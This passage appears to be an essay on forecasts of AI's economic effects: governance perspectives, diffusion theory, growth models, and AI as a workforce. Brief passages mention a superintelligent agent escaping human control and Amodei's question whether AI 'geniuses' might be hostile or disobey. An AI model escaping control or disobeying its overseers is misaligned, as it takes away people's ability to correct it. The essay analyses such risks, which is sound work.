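Researchers on AI governance, who study how governments, companies and other institutions should make decisions about AI, also used the classification. Many had entered the field because they feared that a superintelligent agent might escape human control. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, told them that other dangers deserved attention too. In his slides for a 2019 talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, he called AI a general-purpose technology and stressed that such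 technologies transform military and social life as well as the economy.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, described three perspectives on AI. The superintelligence perspective focuses on an agent far more capable than any person, and is most useful if takeoff is fast. In the ecology perspective, many different AI systems, such as Drexler's services, together exceed what people can do. In the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI is comparable to steam power, electricity and computers, and even mundane AI could change wages, surveillance or the balance of military power. Dafoe thought this last perspective was closest to what most economists and policy analysts believed.

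The perspectives lead to different priorities. Somebody who mainly fears superintelligence should focus on helping the few organisations likely to build it to do so safely. Somebody who expects a general-purpose technology should work with a much wider range of institutions, because the harm may not come from any one developer's mistake. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving armoured warfare and climate change. It is hard to identify one person who could have prevented any of these by being more careful. He called such dangers structural risks, to distinguish them from accidents and deliberate misuse.

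AI could create structural risks without being especially intelligent. Better sensors and image analysis, for instance, might reveal where a country keeps its nuclear missiles and so tempt an enemy to strike first. Competition might also push companies or countries to give up things they value, such as privacy, to keep up with rivals that don't value them.

Dafoe thought that someone who saw AI as a general-purpose technology might see about as much risk as someone worried about superintelligence, but spread over more scenarios. He also thought the two perspectives were compatible, since ordinary AI would shape the world in which any superintelligence appeared. He therefore advised studying a broad range of problems. That seems right given his uncertainty, though he admitted that it makes choosing among them harder.

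Ben Garfinkel (2023), who also worked on AI governance at Oxford, argued in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, though very gradually and at different times in different places. But he thought that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most domains, the closest comparisons would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Both were larger events than the arrival of electricity. Which comparison fits therefore depends on how much human work AI will take over, which can't be predicted from the history of electricity.

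### Ding on diffusion and national power

Dafoe (2022) cited his work with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to support the view that AI's effects would be broad, deep and hard to foresee. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Dafoe argued that electricity changed warfare slowly and mostly indirectly, and that it favoured countries with a strong electrical industry. They expected something similar from AI.

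Ding extended the argument to economic power in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He thinks most of the growth comes from using a general-purpose technology in many industries, where it raises productivity, usually decades after the invention. The country that gains most is therefore the one that spreads the technology most widely. This differs from a common theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. In that theory, the country invents something important, sells it at a high profit while rivals catch up, and uses the wealth to gain power.

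Spreading a general-purpose technology requires many people who can adapt it to particular uses, so a country with brilliant scientists can still do it badly. Ding calls the institutions that produce these people "skill infrastructure". They include engineering schools that train large numbers of competent people, links between those schools and industry, and common technical standards.

Ding's main example is how the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power between 1870 and 1914. If new industries were decisive, Germany should have been the strongest challenger, because it dominated synthetic dyes and had some of the world's best research universities. Ding attributes America's success largely to interchangeable manufacturing, which used specialised machine tools to make parts so alike that workers could assemble them with little fitting by hand. The method spread from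 firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. The United States trained more mechanical engineers than its rivals and standardised parts such as screws, though it did not have the best science. Electricity came too late to explain America's rise, because most American factories reorganised around motors only after the First World War.

Ding makes a good case that leading inventions were not enough. Showing that diffusion was decisive is harder, since the United States also had a huge domestic market, plentiful natural resources and a fast-growing population. The book covers only three industrial revolutions, very few cases to support a general theory.

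For AI, the theory implies that governments should worry less about which country has the best model and more about how many firms can use a good one. Ding recommends training more people to apply AI, including at ordinary colleges. Narayanan and Kapoor later drew on this theory in their essay on normal technology.

Ding's theory depends on diffusion having time to matter. If the country with the best model could use it to improve its next model very quickly, its lead in invention might decide the outcome before other countries had trained their engineers. Ding also treats skilled people as the scarce resource. AI that could adapt itself to a factory or a hospital would reduce the need for them, so a country with poor engineering schools could catch up more easily.

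### The policies that each comparison favours

By 2023, people were comparing AI with many things besides electricity. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and noted which issues each one brings to policymakers' attention. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| AI as | Issues it emphasises |
|---|---|
| Ordinary information technology | Existing industry rules, product safety, government purchasing |
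| Electricity, fire or the combustion engine | Use across industries, inequality, the relative value of capital and labour |
| A tool | Reliability and good engineering |
| An agent | Incentives, conflicts with the people it acts for, harmful interactions between systems |
| A substitute for labour | Retraining and compensation for workers |
| A strategic asset like nuclear weapons | Races between states, global spread |
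| A source of catastrophic risk | Whether AI's goals match human values, whether to pause development |

Comparing AI to electricity draws attention to how people share the gains, and much less to whether a system might pursue its own goals. Treating AI as an ordinary product leads to product-safety law, which, Maas notes, can miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. People also choose comparisons because they already favour a policy. RAND, a research organisation that compared AI with several earlier technologies, observed that people were already using such comparisons to justify proposals for governing AI.

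Comparisons can influence opinion, but perhaps not by much. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which some people read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The first group was more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, and the second put more emphasis on policies like those used in public health, but both groups still favored law enforcement. The experiment was not about AI, and Maas's table shows which policies a comparison suggests, not which laws it has produced.

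Maas wrote that in some sense a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and he wanted policymakers to ask what each one leaves out. This is good advice when someone compares AI with electricity to draw attention to inequality. But someone who uses the same comparison to predict that AI will take decades to change the economy is making a forecast, which can be wrong.

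## Gradual change that ends in explosive growth, 2017 to 2026

Some people expect AI to spread step by step, as electricity did, and still expect the world economy to eventually grow ten times as fast as it does now. They regard each step as ordinary automation and expect the unusual growth to come near the end, when machines can do almost everything. Most people with this view use much the same growth models as more cautious economists, so the two groups disagree mainly about which numbers to put into them.

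### How fast a slow takeoff is

Paul Christiano, who had doubted Bostrom's abrupt takeoff, gave the gradual view its best-known definition in 2018. According to the research group AI Impacts, he defined a takeoff as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano's takeoff is slow only compared with Bostrom's fast one. Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, so he might well call Christiano's moderate.

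Christiano's main reason was that an inferior version of a machine is easier to build than a good one. He therefore expected somebody to build AI slightly below human ability first, and expected that AI to be useful enough to transform the economy already. The objection he took most seriously was that chimpanzees are closely related to humans but would be useless at office work. If AI just below human level were equally useless, it would have little effect until a small improvement suddenly made it transformative. Christiano thought the comparison was weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, while developers do try to make AI useful.

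A takeoff can count as slow by his definition and still feel sudden. Suppose, as in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, that AI does the same work as people and its output triples every year. When AI produces about 1 percent as much as people do, it adds only 2 percent to total output over the following year. Total output then grows by 7, 20 and 50 percent in the next three years, and doubles in the year after that. If people's own output grows a little too, total output also doubles over the first four years, so this takeoff counts as slow.

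The definition describes the shape of the curve but not when it happens. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff may even finish sooner than an abrupt one, because people have more capable AI to work with along the way.

### Why replacing workers could speed up growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), first presented in 2017, treated AI as the next stage of automation after looms, steam engines, electric power and computers. In its models, machines take over people's tasks one at a time. These tasks include producing ideas as well as goods, so AI can speed up both research and manufacturing.

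Economists argue that AI could make growth accelerate by restoring a feedback loop that broke down around 1900. For most of history, a richer society could feed more people, and more people had more ideas, which made society richer still. The loop broke down because families had fewer children as they became richer. If AI can replace workers, an economy can once again turn extra output into extra workers by building computers.

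Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give a version with two equations:

output = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

A is productivity, K is the stock of machines, and I is research spending. The exponent φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the gain from doing more research at once. In the long run, A rises in proportion to I^(λ/φ). Doubling both the machines and the research spending therefore multiplies output by 2^(β + λ/φ).

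Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the United States. In an economy that still needs people, β is about 0.3, so doubling the machines and the research with the same number of workers multiplies output by only about 1.5. Each round of reinvestment brings a smaller gain, and growth slows unless the population rises. But if machines can do all the work, β might be close to 1, since a second copy of every factory and its staff should produce as much as the first. Doubling the machines and the research would then multiply output by 2.5. The extra output could be reinvested in an even larger expansion, and each doubling would take less time than the one before. In this model, growth accelerates whenever β is above 0.68.

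The model fits the broad history of growth reasonably well, although some economists attribute more of that growth to laws and institutions. It must also break down eventually, because growth can't keep accelerating forever.

Aghion and colleagues found that explosive growth was possible if AI automated every task in both production and research. But they put at least as much emphasis on the economist William Baumol's idea that growth may be limited less by what people do well than by "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

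### Weak links

Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of the economy become x times as productive and that the other tasks stay as they were. In a common version of the theory, output changes by a factor of

1 / (s/x + 1 − s).

Gwern applied the same formula to human overseers. If half of all tasks become ten times as productive, output rises by 82 percent, and if they become a hundred times as productive, it rises by 98 percent. Even if they become infinitely productive, output only doubles, because the slow tasks, which economists call weak links, still have to get done.

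Computers are the usual example. Charles Jones, one of the three economists who built the 2017 models, points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes.

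The formula also shows how gradual automation could end in an explosion. Suppose that each year another 1 percent of the original tasks becomes infinitely productive. Output grows by 1 percent in the first year and is still growing by only 2 percent a year when half the tasks are done. Then the pace picks up:

| Share of tasks automated | Output (1 at the start) | Years since output was half as large |
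|---|---|---|
| 92% | 12.5 | 8 |
| 96% | 25 | 4 |
| 98% | 50 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 |

These doublings match Christiano's definition, even though the pace of automation never changed. As fewer tasks remain, each one holds back a larger part of the economy, so automating it brings a larger gain. But if people still had to do the last 5 percent of tasks, output would stop growing at 20 times its original level. Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect a long but not permanent period of modest growth.

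### Estimates of the chance of an explosion

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed growth models of this kind in 2021. He tentatively gave explosive growth (more than 30 percent a year) a 30 percent chance this century if somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI.

In 2023 Davidson added a model of how AI itself improves. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* explain its main quantity, "effective compute", which is the amount of computing used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks. This attracts investment and speeds up the design of better hardware, both of which add to effective compute. The slides also distinguish how quickly AI's abilities grow from how quickly its impact on the world grows. AI could become far more capable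 in a year when few firms changed how they worked.

Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. Besides the feedback between output and ideas, they described a route to such growth that needs no new ideas. They estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. If software could use it as efficiently as a brain does, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output could build digital workers fast enough to grow by 30 percent a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and at ten times the figure they used, a digital worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold difference would delay this growth by roughly eight years. The calculation leaves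 out the cost of robots.

They then considered nine objections. Apart from regulation, the one they found most compelling was that some tasks, especially physical ones, may be much harder to automate than others. If the gains arrived over eighty years, growth might never become explosive. They answered that computing was growing too quickly for such a long delay, and that thirty or forty years seemed about the slowest plausible case. They also argued that the last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains, as in the table above.

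Regulation might hold growth back, but it would have to last for decades and cover most of the world. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to protect its lead in manufacturing, but smugglers defeated the bans. Land and energy seemed less of a problem. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns cover only 1.5 percent of the habitable land. Even with no improvement in efficiency, output could grow about a hundredfold before it ran out of land, which would take more than seventeen years at 30 percent a year. But factories and power stations might take too long to build. China's economy grew about 15 percent a year in its best years, and explosive growth would require the whole world to grow twice as fast.

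AI might also be too unreliable for people to trust it with important decisions. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people for this reason, and if tasks were especially poor substitutes for each other, output would rise about eightfold in total. That growth would be explosive only if it happened within eight years.

Erdil and Besiroglu judged most of these objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth on their own, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. This seems a fair reading of their evidence, though the chance that at least one of the objections prevents it could still be high. They thank Davidson for comments and Open Philanthropy for funding, so their estimate isn't fully independent of his.

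### GATE and the case for broad automation

In March 2025 Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), a model in which investment in computing power and research lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Anyone can run it online with their own assumptions, including how easily the economy gets around bottlenecks, how quickly companies can build data centres, and whether workers who lose their jobs find new ones.

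The model's default settings produced world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which astonished economists reviewing the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. With 2027 only weeks away, the figure now looks far too high. Epoch AI also ran a version with displaced workers, uncertain investors and companies that ignore the wider benefits of their research. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in this version reaches 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and still becomes explosive around full automation.

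GATE assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task, so it can't be evidence that this will happen. It also assumes that a planner invests whatever would be best for everyone. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) puts the model's ideal investment for 2025 at about $25 trillion. The five largest data-centre companies spent about $380 billion that year, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, which would slow automation, and any help that AI gives to research outside AI, which would make growth faster.

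In the common story of explosive growth, AI first automates AI research and then everything else. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* calls this an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion. Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett argued against this story in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. American output per hour grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and they estimate that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment. American businesses also spend about twenty times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, so AI that can do ordinary jobs has a much larger market than AI that does research.

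They also think that research will be hard to automate completely. They judged that only 6 of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The rest included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating laboratory equipment. AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too. They therefore expect several waves of job losses, which everyone would notice, before AI transforms science.

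Faster AI research could still improve AI even if it did little for the rest of the economy. But if researchers need experiments as well as ideas, a shortage of computing power would soon slow their work. Erdil and Barnett calculate that if experiments and ideas are as hard to substitute for each other as machines and workers are in American factories, a self-improving software industry would stall before its efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how easily experiments and ideas can be substituted for each other in AI research.

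Cockburn and colleagues had expected AI's effect on research to matter most. The figure of one fifth is a fairly weak reason to reject that view, because it describes what ordinary increases in research achieved, whereas AI might multiply research a thousandfold. The figure may also understate what past research contributed, since much of the equipment that made workers more productive had to be invented first. The argument about practical laboratory work is stronger, although it applies much less to mathematics or software.

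### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in 2024. His task model is complicated, but as *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, it leads to a very simple rule:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

For the share, Acemoglu started from the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which implied that AI could affect about 20 percent of the economy's tasks. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of these within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision. That left 4.6 percent of all tasks. For the saving, he used experiments in which early AI assistants cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving was about 15 percent. The result is

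0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percent over ten years. That is less than 0.1 percent a year.

The weak-links formula gives the same answer. A 15 percent saving means that a task becomes about 1.18 times as productive, and putting s = 0.046 and x = 1.18 into the formula raises output by 0.7 percent. Acemoglu and the people who predict an explosion can therefore agree on the formula. They disagree about s and x:

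| Share of tasks affected (s) | Times as productive (x) | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.18 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.18 | 3% |
| 20% | 2 | 11% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 50% | unlimited | 100% |
| 90% | unlimited | 900% |

Progress since 2024 has undermined all three of Acemoglu's inputs. The 23 percent figure depends most directly on the price of AI, since a firm won't automate a task if the AI costs more than the worker. Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Their tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill rather than whole jobs, and a firm must also pay to install the AI and check its work. But much more than 23 percent of the exposed tasks could now be worth automating.

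The 27 percent saving came from people using AI as an assistant. An agent that finishes a job by itself could save far more, at least where its work needs little checking. The exposure ratings also assumed a model far more limited than current ones. If firms used AI for all of the original 20 percent of tasks and saved twice as much on each, Acemoglu's rule would give 6 percent over ten years, or about 0.6 percent a year. But even if AI gets cheaper, firms may not be able to reorganise that quickly.

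*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more to what Acemoglu left out. He largely set aside the possibility that AI would speed up research, and his critic thinks faster research alone could double productivity growth. The omission matters less over ten years than over fifty, because firms need time to put new ideas to use. But it means his 0.7 percent estimate covers only one of AI's possible effects on the economy, the savings on existing work.

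Other forecasts lie between Acemoglu's and explosive growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his figures and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his result. The OECD's researchers estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points. RAND compared an economy that uses AI agents with one that limits AI to tools, and estimated that the first would grow 3.8 points faster on average between 2025 and 2045. That estimate assumes that developers have solved the safety problems of agents.

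### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to learn from earlier automation how quickly weak links disappear. Nobody had recorded which tasks machines had taken over and when, so they made what they call a "heroic" measurement by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far each was automated at different dates.

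On these figures, American businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their later growth in total factor productivity if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more kinds of work. The result depends a good deal on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation was, however. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

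Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace of the past seventy years. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti regard the two futures as extremes and expect something in between.

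The fast future is flawed because its growth rate starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. The slow future is less reassuring than it looks, because growth in this simulation eventually approaches 19 percent a year, the rate of Christiano's four-year doubling, if the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth would rise so slowly that people alive today would hardly notice. But the long-run rate is very sensitive to how strongly new ideas feed back into growth. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, reducing that feedback by about 5 percent would cut the rate to 9 percent, and raising it by slightly more than 5 percent would make growth explode.

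Jones and Tonetti's forecasts have also changed between drafts. In early March 2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cited a version in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. By July, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the fastest scenario reached 13 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor still found this too cautious and expected at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

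### Assumptions that separate the forecasts

Two technical assumptions make a big difference even when people agree about how many tasks AI can do. One is how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 no substitution is possible, and at σ = 1 or above there are no weak links, so making even one task infinitely productive would make output infinite. The formula used so far assumes σ = 0.5.

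The other assumption concerns the people whose tasks are automated. In the weak-links formula, they add nothing to the remaining work. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that they move to the remaining tasks, along with the other resources the automated tasks used. The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes in each case if all tasks are equally important at the start.

| Tasks automated without limit | Freed workers and equipment | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
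|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | add nothing elsewhere | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 50% | move to remaining tasks | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | add nothing elsewhere | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 90% | move to remaining tasks | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but it comes from research on a slightly different quantity, how easily machines as a whole can replace workers as a whole. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where AI does most of the work. Economists often illustrate weak links by assuming that no workers change tasks. On that assumption, Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive AI for a third of the economy, roughly all the work people do at computers, would raise output by less than a fifth. That is too pessimistic for the long run, because some programmers would become nurses or electricians (Jones and Tonetti's full simulations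 do let workers change tasks). Assuming that everyone changes tasks is too optimistic for the first few years, because a redundant programmer can't rewire a house without training.

The forecasts also differ over whether any essential work will always need people. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. If even 3 percent of tasks are permanently like this, growth in their model eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. If there are no such tasks, growth explodes. In their slow scenario, the two cases look the same for the next 75 years, so decades of steady growth would not rule out a later explosion.

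Weak links slow the benefits of AI but may not slow its dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that they could even make the dangers arrive sooner. AI has to strengthen nearly every link in the chain to make an economy much richer, but an attacker only has to break one. AI that was superhuman only at programming would add little to output, yet somebody could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

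## AI as a workforce, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, several people who expect rapid change have described advanced AI as a supply of extra workers. If they are right, firms could avoid much of the complementary investment that delayed the gains from electricity. A firm changes very little when it hires another bookkeeper, whereas a factory owner had to redesign the factory to get the full benefit of electric motors.

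### From a virtual professional to a country of geniuses

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One example of such AI was a "virtual professional", a program that could do roughly what an educated person can do from a computer with an internet connection. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train one, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median answer was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. As Epoch AI explains, the method treats computing power as the key bottleneck. It estimates when somebody might train a virtual professional, but not how long firms would take to employ one.

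Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected this to happen much sooner. His essay collection *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), published that June, predicted that AI would soon look less like a tool and more like a "drop-in remote worker". The abstract of his talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that September calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI will match people in most intellectual work by 2027. He extrapolated from growth in the computing used to train the best models and in the efficiency of their algorithms, each of which was increasing about threefold a year, or about tenfold together.

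Aschenbrenner also expected developers to remove some obvious handicaps. *Situational Awareness Summarized* lists two: models could not yet think about a problem for long, and they could not use a computer as people do. The best model of the time could search the web but couldn't work in Excel. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Latest from Leopold on AGI*, he thought that once such AI workers existed, hundreds of millions of them could do a decade of research on algorithms in a year or less.

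In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Dario Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and had been a technical adviser on Cotra's report. Each of these AIs would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could use a keyboard, a mouse, video and the internet, direct laboratory equipment, and work alone for weeks, asking for clarification when needed. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He expected 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in the five to ten years after that, including the elimination of most cancer and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan.

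Amodei published a darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026, a date inferred from Fortune's report (2026) the next day. The essay kept his earlier definition and asked what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. Amodei repeated his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, but agreed that it was probably not displacing workers yet. He also thought the economy might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, doubling output every four to seven years.

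In the first essay, the country of geniuses is mostly research staff who do as they are asked. In the second, Amodei asks whether the country might be hostile or might belong to a dictator. Nobody could dismiss such a country the way an employer can dismiss a bad bookkeeper. Describing AI as a workforce therefore leaves open whether the workers will obey, which was the main question in the earlier debate about agents.

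### Why a worker might need less preparation than a motor

Aschenbrenner argued explicitly that firms would adopt drop-in AI workers faster than chatbots. Firms had to do a lot of tedious work to get value from the chatbots of 2024, such as connecting them to company records and redesigning procedures around their weaknesses. A drop-in worker would require much less of this work, because firms already know how to give a new remote employee an account, a manager and some documents to read. He thought firms might still be adapting to weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, so AI's economic value would jump instead of rising smoothly.

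Factories had to be redesigned to get the full benefit of electricity, but AI that can do everything a remote employee does would fit into offices as they are, because offices are already designed for people. This is a serious objection to the expectation that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did.

But factories could also adopt electricity without being redesigned, as the Taftville mill did, and those that kept their old shafts gained little on the factory floor. AI that fills existing jobs might similarly miss the gains from redesigning the firm.

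Even so, a replacement for labour would be worth far more than a replacement for a steam engine, because wages are a much larger share of costs than power was. If wages are 60 percent of a firm's costs and AI can do half the work at a tenth of the price, total costs fall by 27 percent without any redesign. Manufacturers usually gained about as much from rebuilding around motors. On this argument, AI doesn't have to transform how firms work, as long as it can do the work of whole employees.

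### Turning chips into workers

Amodei wrote that the computers used to train a model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. The number of full-time workers that a data centre can replace is

(operations available per year) / (operations per token × tokens per hour of work × hours in a working year).

The following assumptions are round numbers, and the last one is little more than a guess:

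- The data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 30 percent of that capacity.
- The model performs 10¹² operations for each token it reads or writes. This would be typical of a model that uses 500 billion of its internal numbers, or parameters, for each token.
- A person works 2,000 hours a year, while the data centre never stops.
- The model needs 100,000 tokens to do what a person does in an hour.

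The data centre then processes 30 million tokens a second, which is 300 hours of human work. Over a year, that comes to about 9.5 billion hours, or 4.7 million full-time workers. Changing the least certain assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Tokens per hour of human work | Capacity used | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 47 million |
| 100,000 | 30% | 4.7 million |
| 1 million | 30% | 470,000 |
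| 1 million | 10% | 160,000 |

With the original assumptions, doing the work of 50 million people would take about a million chips, or ten million if each genius worked ten times as fast as a person. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, each of the 4.7 million workers costs about $370 a year. In the last row the cost is about $11,000, which is still less than most office workers earn in rich countries. The price customers pay can differ from this cost. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, wrote in November that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

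The calculation assumes that the model can do the work. If it can't learn what a client wants from the documents it has, running a million copies will only produce more wrong answers. The calculation also leaves out what else the workers would need. A million extra biologists, for example, would soon run short of laboratories.

### Amodei's own list of limits

Amodei did not expect his geniuses to transform the world in days. He borrowed an idea from economics, that an air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot, and asked what would run short once intelligence was abundant. His list had five items:

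- **The speed of the outside world:** cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data:** particle physicists have more theories than measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence would help mainly by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.
- **Complexity:** even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
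- **Human constraints:** laws, habits and governments change slowly, and some obstacles exist to protect people.
- **Physical laws:** nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

The first and fourth of these bottlenecks are much the same as those that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Unlike them, Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of the bottlenecks over time. For example, scientists might develop cell cultures that replace some animal experiments, or governments might improve the rules for clinical trials.

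He thinks that a handful of discoveries, such as gene editing, account for most progress in biology, and that better scientists could have made many of them years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He guesses that, with enough talent, such discoveries could come ten times as often. But he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not everything works the first time.

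Clinical trials are a test of this reasoning. Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. He says approval can be quick when a treatment works very well, and cites the nine months it took to approve the mRNA vaccines against COVID. That example is less typical than he suggests, because the virus was infecting so many people that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would have to wait for healthy people to become ill, however good the drug was. Amodei does recognise this problem for treatments against ageing, and hopes biological measurements will reveal their effects early.

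Economists can accept all five limits and still disagree with Amodei about how strong they are. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) gave more weight than he did to human imperfections and to institutional and legal constraints. The weak-links formula also supports stronger limits, since work that people do at computers is only part of the economy. Growth of 10 to 20 percent a year would require AI to speed up much physical work too, which Amodei expects it to do by designing and controlling robots.

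### Tests on paid work

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI can do work that people pay for. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. They were worth $144,000 in total, about $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An AI agent attempts each whole project, and human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

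When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Some failures were incomplete or unusable files, but the most common problem was poor quality. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent in July 2026, though the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. The new models also had better agent software, so not all of the improvement came from the models themselves.

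A 16 percent success rate is a very large improvement in about eight months, but the AI is still far from a drop-in replacement for a human worker. Suppose an employer gives every project to the AI first and hires a freelancer whenever the result isn't good enough. Even if the AI is free, the employer saves money only if checking its work costs less than about $95 a project. At the original success rate, the limit would have been $15. An employer who can tell in advance which projects suit the AI would do better.

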